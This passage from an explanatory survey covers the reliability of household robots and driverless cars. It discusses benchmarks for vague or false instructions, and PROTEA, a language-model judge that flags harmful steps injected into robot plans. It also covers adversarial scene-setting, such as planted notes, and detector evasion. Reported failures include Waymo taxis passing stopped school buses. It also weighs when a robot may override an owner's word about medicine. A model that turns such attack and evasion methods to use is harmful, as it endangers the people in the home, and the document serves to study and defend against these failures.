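For each of the $N$ instructions, $S^r_i$ is 1 if the agent reached the room, $S^d_i$ is 1 if its answer was correct, and $C_i$ is the share of the room's objects that it saw. $p_i$ is the length of its search, and $\ell_i$ is the length of a reference search. An agent that searches for half or twice the reference length loses half its score. The best version of ROAM scores 6.1%, and DUET scores 4.2%.

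These scores make the agents look worse than they are. By this formula, an agent that spots the object from the doorway and stops there scores close to zero, although it had no reason to search further. A short search is a fault only if the agent concludes that the object is missing, because only a thorough search can show that the tablets aren't in the kitchen.

### Short requests and vague ones

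People leave out a lot when they talk to each other, usually without trouble. *VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots can cope with this too. The team shortened 1,303 household instructions and had people confirm that each short version was still clear and possible to carry out. For example, "heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread", and "pick up the knife, cut the bread" became "cut the bread".

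In simulation, six agents succeeded 19.65% less often with the short versions and returned empty plans 54.10% more often. Both are relative changes, so a rise in empty plans from 2% to about 3% would be a 54% increase. Despite the benchmark's name, the short instructions are not vague in the way "put that away" is. The agent should act on each one, so an empty plan is a failure.

Whether an instruction is clear can depend on what the robot remembers. One of VagueBench's examples shortens "put the cup back into the fridge" to "put the cup back", which is clear to an agent that remembers taking the cup from the fridge. RoboAbstention's instructions come with no history, so the same words would be too vague to act on there. Most current policies also act without history, which makes it harder for them to follow instructions phrased the way people usually talk.

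When a request is unclear, a planner can ask for clarification. The planner in *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) asks follow-up questions or reports that it lacks information. One test request was to fetch "the book I was reading yesterday", and another involved a skateboard that didn't exist. The planner reportedly responded appropriately, but the team wrote only ten unclear requests and ten impossible ones. The planner also had a complete list of the objects in the building, so it could tell there was no skateboard without searching for one.

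On 150 ordinary tasks, the same planner succeeded 89% of the time, against 27% for the best alternative. But if the planner asked a question, it got an automatic reply telling it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often it would interrupt an owner unnecessarily.

### Lies that a picture can't expose

RoboAbstention and VLN-NF both test claims that a camera can check, at least after a search. An operator's lie may concern something that no camera can see. If the owner says that the tablets have expired and the date is on the underside of the packet, the image $o$ will look the same whether or not the claim is true. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the claim is true after the robot has looked:

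$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid o)}{P(\text{false}\mid o)} = \frac{P(o\mid\text{true})}{P(o\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

When the image would look the same either way, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. A better vision model wouldn't help, because the picture contains no evidence about the date. But if the owner says a visibly full strip is empty, the fraction is close to zero and one look is enough to reject the claim.

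The robot can often get a more useful view by turning a packet over to read the date or opening a box to see what is inside. But some claims have no visible evidence. If the owner says that their doctor has told them to stop taking their tablets, there may be nothing in the house for the robot to check.

When an instruction conflicts with what a robot observes, asking the operator about it works well if the operator has made a mistake. An owner who tells the robot to throw out a packet because it has expired will probably withdraw the instruction on hearing that it is dated next year. An owner who is lying can just repeat the lie, so the robot would need to ask someone else, such as another member of the household or a carer.

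Checking who is speaking helps the robot judge what the speaker is likely to know and is entitled to decide, since owners know more about their own prescriptions than guests do. It protects the owner from a visitor who falsely claims that the tablets have expired, but it doesn't help when the owner is lying.

A robot can also compare a claim with what happened earlier. If it put a full strip on the table ten minutes ago and nobody has been in the room since, it has reason to doubt that the strip is now empty.

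### How sure the robot should be

The robot can decide what to do without settling whether the owner is telling the truth. Suppose throwing the tablets away is worth 1 if they have expired and $-100$ if they haven't, and leaving them alone is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that the owner's claim is true, throwing them away is worth $p - 100(1-p)$ on average. By the same rule as for signs, the robot should act on the claim only if $p$ is above 100/101, or about 99%.

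Suppose that turning the packet over always reveals whether the tablets have expired, but lowers the payoff by 0.05. The robot then throws the tablets away only if they have expired, so the expected payoff of checking first is $p - 0.05$.

| Probability that the claim is true | Throw them away | Leave them | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −49.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 95% | −4.05 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 99.5% | 0.495 | 0 | 0.945 |
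| 99.99% | 0.990 | 0 | 0.950 |

With these numbers, checking is the best choice whenever the probability is between 5% and 99.95%. The robot therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the owner's honesty, which it probably wouldn't have. It only needs to recognize that a mistake would have serious consequences and that turning over a packet takes little effort.

Some checks are less reliable than this. Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recalled the wrong location for an object about one time in seven. If an owner were wrong about expiry dates equally often, the claim would be true about 86% of the time. With a check that missed one false claim in ten, the robot would then lose about 0.6 on average, so it should leave the tablets alone or find a second way to check.

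The robot could also choose a less drastic action. Putting the tablets in a drawer clears the table just as well, and the owner can take them out again. If the loss from a mistake is then only 1, the robot needs to be just over 50% sure.

An owner might fairly object that the tablets are theirs and that a robot should not check their word. The robot's designer chooses the numbers, and setting the penalty at 100 overrides some of the owner's authority. The rule does let the robot act on the owner's word when little is at stake. If the owner says that a yoghurt has gone off, the robot can just throw it away, because a mistake would waste only a yoghurt. For medicine, the objection is stronger when the owner has heard the robot's warning and repeated the request, because a simple mistake is then much less likely.

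### Medicine in a box

A closed cardboard box looks the same whether or not there is medicine inside. A robot that put the medicine there could avoid throwing out the box by keeping a record of its earlier steps. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record to guard against a planner that turns an honest request into a harmful plan. According to Popular Science, the Binghamton University team also showed at the robotics conference IROS in 2026 that a planner can change a plan if someone has tampered with it. In such a case, the operator may have done nothing wrong, and the software that moves the arm can't detect the change.

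PROTEA begins with a list of the objects in the home and removes those that have nothing to do with the plan. It then goes through the plan one step at a time. At step $t$, a separate language model acts as a judge:

$$y_t = f(V, E_t, a_t, H_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = \text{update}(E_t, a_t)$$

The judge receives the valid actions $V$, the current state of the relevant objects $E_t$, the next action $a_t$ and the earlier actions $H_t$. Its answer $y_t$ is either "malicious" or "not malicious". If the answer is "not malicious", a second call to the model updates the state, and PROTEA moves on to the next step. For example, after the robot puts medicine in a box, the state records that the box contains medicine. If a later step puts the box in the bin, the judge can use this record to flag the step as malicious, even though throwing away a box is usually harmless.

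To test this, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour into them, using 91 behaviours they had written by hand. In the hardest plans, at least five innocent steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check in which the judge read the whole plan at once. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

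| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

With these three judges, checking each step caught about as many harmful plans as reading the whole plan but raised many more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, nearly a third of PROTEA's alarms were false, compared with 7% for the whole-plan check. Innocent steps can look suspicious in isolation, and the judges flagged a robot for merely approaching a bin. They also flagged throwing away clean towels, which the team counted as wasteful but harmless, though many owners would agree with the judges.

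Three other models caught substantially more harmful plans with PROTEA, even when the harmful steps were far apart. When they read whole plans instead, LLaMA 3.3-70B missed 21% of the harmful ones, Mixtral-8x22B 47% and Phi-4 49%. The team therefore recommends choosing the method to suit the model. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA was "reasonably accurate". That is a fair description of how well it catches harmful plans, but in a home where almost every plan is harmless, a much larger share of the alarms would be false than in this test.

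Across all the models, the hardest harm to detect was the loss of important items such as keys, wallets and phones. HazardArena's judge had the same weakness. Keeping track of earlier steps helped most with this kind of harm, so PROTEA may protect the owner's tablets better than its overall figures suggest.

The team also had a real robot arm carry out a plan from the dataset in which medicine is thrown away with its box. This showed that such a plan is physically possible, but the accuracy figures come from written plans with a complete list of objects. A home robot's list would have gaps. If the owner put the medicine in the box while the robot was in another room, the list would still show the box as empty, and the robot would have to open it to find out.

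## What test results show about reliability

A robot that opens every closed box before throwing it out may still throw away medicine one time in ten or one time in ten thousand, a difference that matters to its owner. Testers usually report a success rate, but the same rate can mean very different things depending on how many trials were run and what situations the robot faced in them.

Reliability is the probability that a robot behaves acceptably under stated conditions. If $D$ describes how often each set of conditions $c$ comes up, then

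$$R(D) = P_{c \sim D}(\text{acceptable behaviour in } c)$$

Robustness is how well reliability holds up when conditions change from $D$ to $D'$. A tester can measure it by the drop in reliability, $R(D) - R(D')$. On LIBERO-PRO, π0's success rate fell from above 90% to zero when the objects moved, so the claim that π0 succeeds nine times in ten is neither true nor false unless it specifies the objects' positions.

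The tester also has to define "acceptable". Figure counted any safety intervention in its home trial as a failure, but a benchmark that checks only whether a plate reached the sink gives a full score to a robot that broke a glass on the way.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a robot clears a table $n$ times without failing. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that would make the run less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate left is

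$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last column of the table shows how easily a robot that fails in 1% of layouts could produce the same clean run.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of a clean run if 1% of layouts cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

Robot experiments often have ten or twenty trials per task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 83.2%. This is a little lower than the table implies because the survey uses an interval that allows for error in both directions. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses another standard formula, which gives a range of 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten trials and 24% to 76% for five in ten.

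Small numbers of trials also make it hard to say which of two robot policies is better. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials of a pancake task and another in 11 of 17, or 83% against 65%. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the first policy is better is just under 90%. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, it would be practically certain that the first policy is better. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a paper reports only the percentages.

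Better statistical methods can reduce the number of trials needed. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) notes that earlier methods could require more trials than necessary for a given level of confidence. *Physical AI* describes a test for comparing two policies that lets researchers stop early and needs up to 32% fewer trials. This helps a laboratory with one robot arm, but 20 trials still provide much less evidence than 300.

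All of this assumes independent trials, and robot trials often share a table, an operator or a camera position. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), an operator resets and randomises the scene before every real attempt, which makes the assumption more reasonable. Figure's home trial is harder to treat this way. Its 237 successes in 420 attempts would give a range of about 52% to 61% if the attempts were independent, but they took place in only 30 homes, an average of 14 each. A standard correction for such groups is

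$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per home and $\rho$ is how strongly results within a home resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the 420 attempts would be worth about 117 independent ones, and the range would widen to roughly 47% to 65%. If the home decided everything, they would be worth 30. For the same reason, 300 clean runs at one table say very little about the next table.

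### Average-case and worst-case risk

Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the robot fails under conditions $c$, and $C$ the set of conditions that could arise. Then

$$\text{average-case risk} = \sum_{c \in C} P(c)\,p(c), \qquad \text{worst-case risk} = \max_{c \in C}\, p(c)$$

A table-clearing robot might always fail on 1% of table layouts and never on the others. Its average-case risk would be 1%, and its worst-case risk would be 100%. If it clears three tables on an ordinary day, it has a 3% chance of failing that day. A tester who tries 100 random layouts has a 63% chance of finding the problem. A visitor who knows which layouts cause the failure and can set the table can make the robot fail every time.

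Average-case risk is the right measure when nobody chooses the conditions and the harms can sensibly be added up. For example, an owner who wants to know how many plates the robot will break in a year needs the average. Worst-case risk matters when someone who gains from a failure can arrange the scene, as in EnvTrap. It also matters when a single failure would be so harmful that knowing it is rare gives little reassurance, such as losing a strip of heart medicine that someone needs.

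The worst case needs limits. If $C$ includes everything that could happen, including someone smashing the robot with a hammer, the worst-case risk is 100% for every robot and can't help anyone choose between them. EnvTrap set a limit by letting its attacker move objects no more than half a metre.

Many homes fall somewhere in between. If someone sets the table to cause a failure on a fraction $q$ of occasions, and otherwise the layout is random, the overall risk for the robot above is

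$$(1-q)\times 0.01 + q \times 1$$

At $q = 1\%$, the failure rate is about 2%, so sabotaging one table in a hundred doubles the number of failures. A developer who tests only random layouts would miss half of them.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence that a machine can be reliable outside the laboratory, and no household robot has a record close to theirs. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, according to EVwire.

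The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers appears to be Waymo's own, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and uses human crash rates matched by vehicle type, road type and location. The largest reduction was in injury-reported crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent for Waymo.

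*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer and independent study, reaches a similar conclusion but has not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. Their main difficulty was that crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers aren't comparable. Until 2025, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that standard, driverless Waymos had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles.

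That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. If chance variation in the count of 64 crashes were the only source of error, the true reduction would be between about 60% and 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers at the four-city average would have had about two crashes in that distance.

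The judgement about what a reasonable person would report is subjective, though two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The study excludes freeways, where the cars did not yet drive without a human. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the taxis often travel empty, which lowers their injury figures because fewer people could be hurt. Empty trips don't affect the overall crash rate in the same way. The human drivers' figures also include old cars with few safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a separate study of insurance claims compared Waymo with recent models only, and still found that Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

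These results apply only to Waymo, the only company that publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files crash reports, but it can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen.

The IIHS study covers too few miles to show whether the taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. The companies reported no fatal crashes for the period, but by the rule above, none in 50 million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 per 100 million. American roads as a whole have a little over one death per 100 million miles. There is now somewhat more evidence on serious injuries. In its March 2026 update, summarised by EVwire, Waymo claimed that its taxis had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. That implies about three such crashes, compared with an expected 48. The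 figures are the company's own, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

On the whole, there is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers on the city streets they served. The evidence covers average-case risk, on streets where hardly anyone was trying to cause a crash.

### Stopping for a school bus and driving on

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis began stopping for such buses and then driving past them while the signals were still on.

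Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Its software had long included a rule against blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a taxi waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on to make room. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

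The taxi detected the bus and responded correctly at first, so its perception was good enough. It failed at comprehension, Endsley's second level. A person knows that the driver of a bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children and isn't trying to leave. The software had a rule about school buses and a rule about not obstructing them, and it applied the wrong one.

An incident in Atlanta that September may have been different. According to NHTSA, a taxi stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, near students who were getting off. Waymo told ConsumerAffairs that the flashing lights and the stop sign were not visible from the taxi's angle, which would make this a failure of perception. But Waymo also said the taxi kept a safe distance from the children, so it had presumably detected them. Children getting off a stopped school bus are good evidence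 that it is unloading, even for a driver who can't see its lights.

NHTSA had only this one report when it opened its investigation in October. The Independent reported that the agency thought other incidents had probably happened already, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. The agency was right, and Austin's school district eventually documented 23 incidents (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

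Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and said, when it announced the recall in December, that it believed the fix was sufficient. Austin had recorded another violation on 1 December, before the announcement.

A later case had the same outcome but a different cause, a remote worker's error. On 12 January 2026, an automated taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Stopping and requesting help was what a cautious robot should do when it is uncertain. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated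 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked, because most of the known violations came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and citations depend on a camera or police officer being present.

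These failures may well have been rare. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If they handled 3,000 a week during the seven weeks in which the 12 citations occurred, about one encounter in 1,750 led to a citation. At that rate, a tester who staged 60 random encounters would have had a 97% chance of seeing no failures. The true failure rate was probably higher, since many violations must have gone unrecorded.

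Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either, because nobody was hit. Besides, the peer-reviewed comparison ends in January 2025 and the IIHS data in December 2024, months before the release that caused the problem. A reliability figure describes the software version it was measured on. Millions of safe miles with the previous version are still relevant to the parts the update didn't change, but they can't rule out a fault that the update introduced.

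Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argued in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge this technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video or isolated incident. That is the right way to judge whether Waymo's taxis crash less than human drivers, but the school bus violations weren't isolated. Every car in the fleet ran the same software, so a misunderstanding of stop arms wasn't limited to one car, as it would be with a human driver. The fair measure is violations per school bus encounter, for Waymo and for human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing gives no figures.

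Other investigations and recalls from 2026 raise similar questions about context. On 23 January, a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Using a model, it estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given that it was beside an elementary school at drop-off time with children nearby. Waymo's estimate appears to assume that the human driver would have started at the same speed as the car, but a driver who took the school and the children into account might have been going more slowly.

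In May, Waymo recalled software that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Much as in the school bus case, the car had the relevant information, but that information had too little effect on its driving. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026).

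### From simulation to a physical robot

Simulation is the obvious way to run enough trials, since 300 clean runs take weeks with a robot arm but minutes on a large computer. How well the results apply to a physical robot depends on what the tester wants to learn.

Simulators can be useful for showing that a failure exists, or that one layout is worse than another. Physical tests confirmed the direction of the simulated results for both EnvTrap's traps and the patterned ball that disrupted π0.

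Absolute rates carry over less well from simulation to physical robots. In EnvTrap's safe scenes, the physical robots completed far fewer tasks than the simulated ones. Simulated scores can also be far too high for every policy and still rank the policies correctly, so the strong correlation reported for SimplerEnv isn't enough to predict how often a particular robot will fail in a kitchen.

*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and measured 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 240 miles. The paper compares this with a human rate of 1.86 per million miles and concludes that the simulator can estimate crash rates, but it reports no real crash rate for Autoware to check the estimate against. The test also gave the software the true position of every object and the state of every traffic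 light, so it left out perception errors. The result is good evidence that the planner has serious faults, but poor evidence of how often a car running it would crash.

A simulator also contains only what someone thought to include. Waymo's school bus fix passed the company's validation before release. Validation would have caught the January incident only if it had included a remote worker giving the wrong answer.

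Simulated trials therefore can't replace physical ones in the arithmetic above. Ten thousand simulated runs without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.03%, but only for the simulated robot. If the physical robot has had 60 runs without a failure, its bound is still 5%, unless the tester has good evidence about how closely the simulation matches the physical robot. Simulation is more useful for finding suspicious layouts, which the tester can then build on a real table.

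### What a better test would report

A developer that wants to show its robot can clear tables without being misled by notes could start by setting each table twice, identically except for the note. Suppose the robot succeeds at 32 of 40 tables without the note and 25 with it. If the two sets of results are treated as unrelated groups, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But if the robot failed at eight tables only when the note was there, and at one only when it wasn't, the tester can ignore the other 31, where the note made no difference. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to one only about 4% of the time. Testing each table a third time with a harmless note would show whether the words mattered or just the presence of paper.

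The developer should publish the number of trials along with the percentage, and say how many homes, tables and operators the trials involved. It should also define failure in advance and name the software version. *Physical AI* points out that even changing how often the robot issues commands, or how much of its recent past it can use, alters the system under test.

Results for rare but important situations need to be reported separately. If one table in a hundred has medicine on it, a robot that always throws medicine away can still score 99% overall. The developer would need 300 trials with medicine on the table, all without a failure, to put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of that failure.

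Tests on random tables, however many are run, estimate only the robot's average performance. To learn about the worst case, the developer should also hire somebody to try to make the robot fail, and state how long that person has and what they may do, such as moving objects, leaving notes or lying to the robot. The bounds above don't apply to this part of the test, because the tester chooses each scene based on what happened in the last one. If the tester finds no weakness in a day, there may still be one that would take more time or a better tester to find. If the tester does make the robot fail, they should repeat the same scene 20 times, because a trick that works once may be an accident, but a visitor could use one that works 18 times out of 20.

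## When people are right to trust a robot

Even if a developer runs all these tests and publishes every result, an owner might leave the robot alone with things it can't handle. That looks like misplaced trust, although some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for any attitude towards a machine.

### Kant's neighbours

In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Her example was Immanuel Kant, who reportedly took his walks so punctually that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they had relied only on his habits. Baier argued that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, which is why they can betray that trust.

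The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but can't trust it, because it has no feelings towards them and can't answer for what it does. By that standard, a robot that throws away someone's tablets hasn't betrayed that person, because a policy learned from demonstrations has no goodwill towards anyone. Ryan also worried that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it.

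The argument that people can trust a robot, and not only rely on it, draws on another part of Baier's account. Trusting people usually means letting them look after something valuable and leaving some of the decisions to them. A babysitter may decide when to serve supper, but not to paint the nursery purple. A robot that clears a table has to decide what counts as rubbish, whereas a clock has no such decisions to make. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has also argued that people can trust objects, in the sense that they stop questioning them. A climber trusts a rope in this way, and an owner who leaves the room while a robot works trusts the robot in the same way.

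Trust in Baier's sense depends on goodwill, and a robot doesn't gain goodwill by being left to make decisions. The owner should therefore keep that kind of trust for the people who made and sold it. But leaving decisions to the robot changes the evidence the owner needs. A record of punctuality was enough for Kant's neighbours, but the owner needs to know that the robot chooses correctly when the facts change, which a long record of clearing similar tables can't show.

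### Matching trust to the machine

Engineers use "trust" more loosely, for a willingness to depend on a machine when something could go wrong. In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads people to use a machine where it will fail, and too little leads them to ignore a machine that would have helped. With $p(c)$ again as the chance that the robot fails under conditions $c$, and $T(c)$ as the chance a person gives it of behaving acceptably, calibrated trust means

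$$T(c) \approx 1 - p(c) \quad \text{for each } c$$

The words "for each $c$" are important. A robot might behave acceptably at 99% of tables without medicine but only 40% of tables with it. If one table in twenty has medicine, the robot's overall rate is about 96%. An owner who expects 96% everywhere is right on average but overestimates the robot by 56 percentage points at tables with medicine. Lee and See called the ability to tell such cases apart the "resolution" of trust.

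They also distinguished what people base their trust on: the machine's past performance, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. A video of a robot folding towels is evidence only of its performance with towels. Viewers tend to infer much more from it, a mistake Brooks described as confusing performance with competence. The inference is reasonable when the folder is a person, because almost anyone who can fold a towel neatly can also tell medicine from sweets. A robot's abilities aren't linked in the same way, and π0.5 could move a bowl skilfully yet fail to follow an instruction to put it on the stove.

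Fluent language may have a similar effect. In a 2024 experiment by Callie Kim, Christine Lee and Bilge Mutlu, people did tasks with a text agent, a voice agent or a robot, all powered by a language model. People expected more of the robot's gestures and other non-verbal behaviour. The robot was good at building a connection with them but weaker at communicating logically. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured trust more directly, though with language models that had no body. People overestimated how often the models' answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the explanations were worded to reflect the model's own uncertainty. If the result carries over to robots, a planner that gives a long reason for binning the tablets could persuade an owner who would have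 questioned a short one.

### The robot in the smoke

In a well-known 2016 experiment on excessive trust in robots, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. The robot took an efficient route for half of the 26 people in the main study, but for the others it first went into the wrong room and circled there. A hidden researcher controlled it throughout.

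Each volunteer then worked in the meeting room with the door closed while artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost. The researchers had expected those 13 to ignore it.

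Thirteen out of thirteen is compatible with a true rate as low as 79%, which is still high. But following the robot may not have been a mistake. The smoke was in the corridor that led to the familiar exit, so leaving another way made some sense, and a robot that had trouble finding a meeting room might still have had the right emergency route programmed into it. The volunteers were in a university building for a study, and some may have assumed that nobody would put them in danger.

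In a small follow-up that deals with part of this, the robot pointed six other people to a dark room with furniture across the doorway and no visible way out. Only two went back out the way they had come in. Six people are too few for a percentage, but what the other four did is hard to explain by the quality of the robot's advice. The robot was labeled as an emergency guide, which may have given it some of the authority of the guard's uniform in Bickman's experiment.

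People who stop checking a robot lose the chance to notice that somebody else has misled it. For example, if someone tricks a robot into picking up tablets, an owner who is watching can still stop it.

### Grounds for reliance

A manufacturer can give an owner better grounds for trust than a video, such as a statement of the conditions in which the robot works. Developers of driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain. For a household robot, they might cover lighting, floors, the weight of objects and whether medicine may be present. The statement helps only if somebody can tell whether the conditions hold. An owner can check the lighting, but can hardly inspect every pile of books for one that will fall. The statement also gives little protection against deception, since a visitor can deceive the robot while the conditions hold, or make them seem to hold by putting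 tablets in a sweet packet. The manufacturer could add a condition that nobody is trying to mislead the robot, but no owner could verify it.

The robot could instead monitor the conditions itself and report when it is outside them. A common method scores how unfamiliar the camera image is and stops the robot when the score exceeds a threshold. This might catch a strange printed pattern or a somersaulting Marine. It would probably miss a handwritten note on a kitchen table, because such notes are familiar, and it could not detect a lie from the owner about an expiry date. An attacker can also design an input to stay under the threshold. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting manipulated images. A planner can also decline an instruction in words, though the planners in RoboAbstention seldom did so unless their prompt described when they should.

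Limits on speed and force hold up much better, provided that they run on separate hardware from the policy. The energy of a moving arm is $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, so an arm at a quarter of the speed has a sixteenth of the energy. A controller that measures the motors and cuts the speed doesn't read notes or listen to visitors, so no sentence can talk it out of the limit. Another method keeps the robot at a safe distance from people. In simplified form, the distance needed is

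$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's, $t_r$ the time the system takes to react, $t_s$ the time the robot takes to stop, $d_s$ the distance it covers while braking, and $C$ an allowance for measurement error. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.4, $S$ is 1.1 metres plus the allowance. This protection depends on a sensor that detects people, so somebody could defeat it by deceiving that sensor, but a note saying that the room is empty would have no effect.

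Speed and force limits on a robot arm protect people only from collisions. The arm can stay within them and still drop heart medicine into a bin or hand a knife to a toddler.

A safety case can also justify trust in a robot. In this documented argument, the manufacturer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. "The robot does not throw away medicine" might rest on claims about recognising packets and asking the owner, and on an assumption that labels are genuine. Writing down the assumption doesn't make it true, but it lets readers see where a visitor with a false label could invalidate the argument. The argument holds under deception only if it treats deceivers as a hazard and includes results from testers who tried to mislead the robot.

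A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that many of those who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A robot company whose machines have cleared a million tables could easily make the same assumption. An owner can't judge a safety case alone, so its value depends largely on whether someone independent has tried to find fault with it.

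### What the EU will require from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes some of these grounds compulsory. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027, to line up with another law on the security of digital products. In November 2026, an article in the trade magazine Interempresas, *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, still gave the January date, including for the duty to record interventions in a machine's software.

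The provision that comes closest to addressing deception requires control systems, where the circumstances and risks call for it, to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". That wording isn't limited to hacking, so it could arguably cover a planted note. A separate provision on "corruption" requires protection for critical hardware, software and data. It fits an intruder who replaces the robot's software better than a visitor who writes a note, because the note changes nothing inside the robot.

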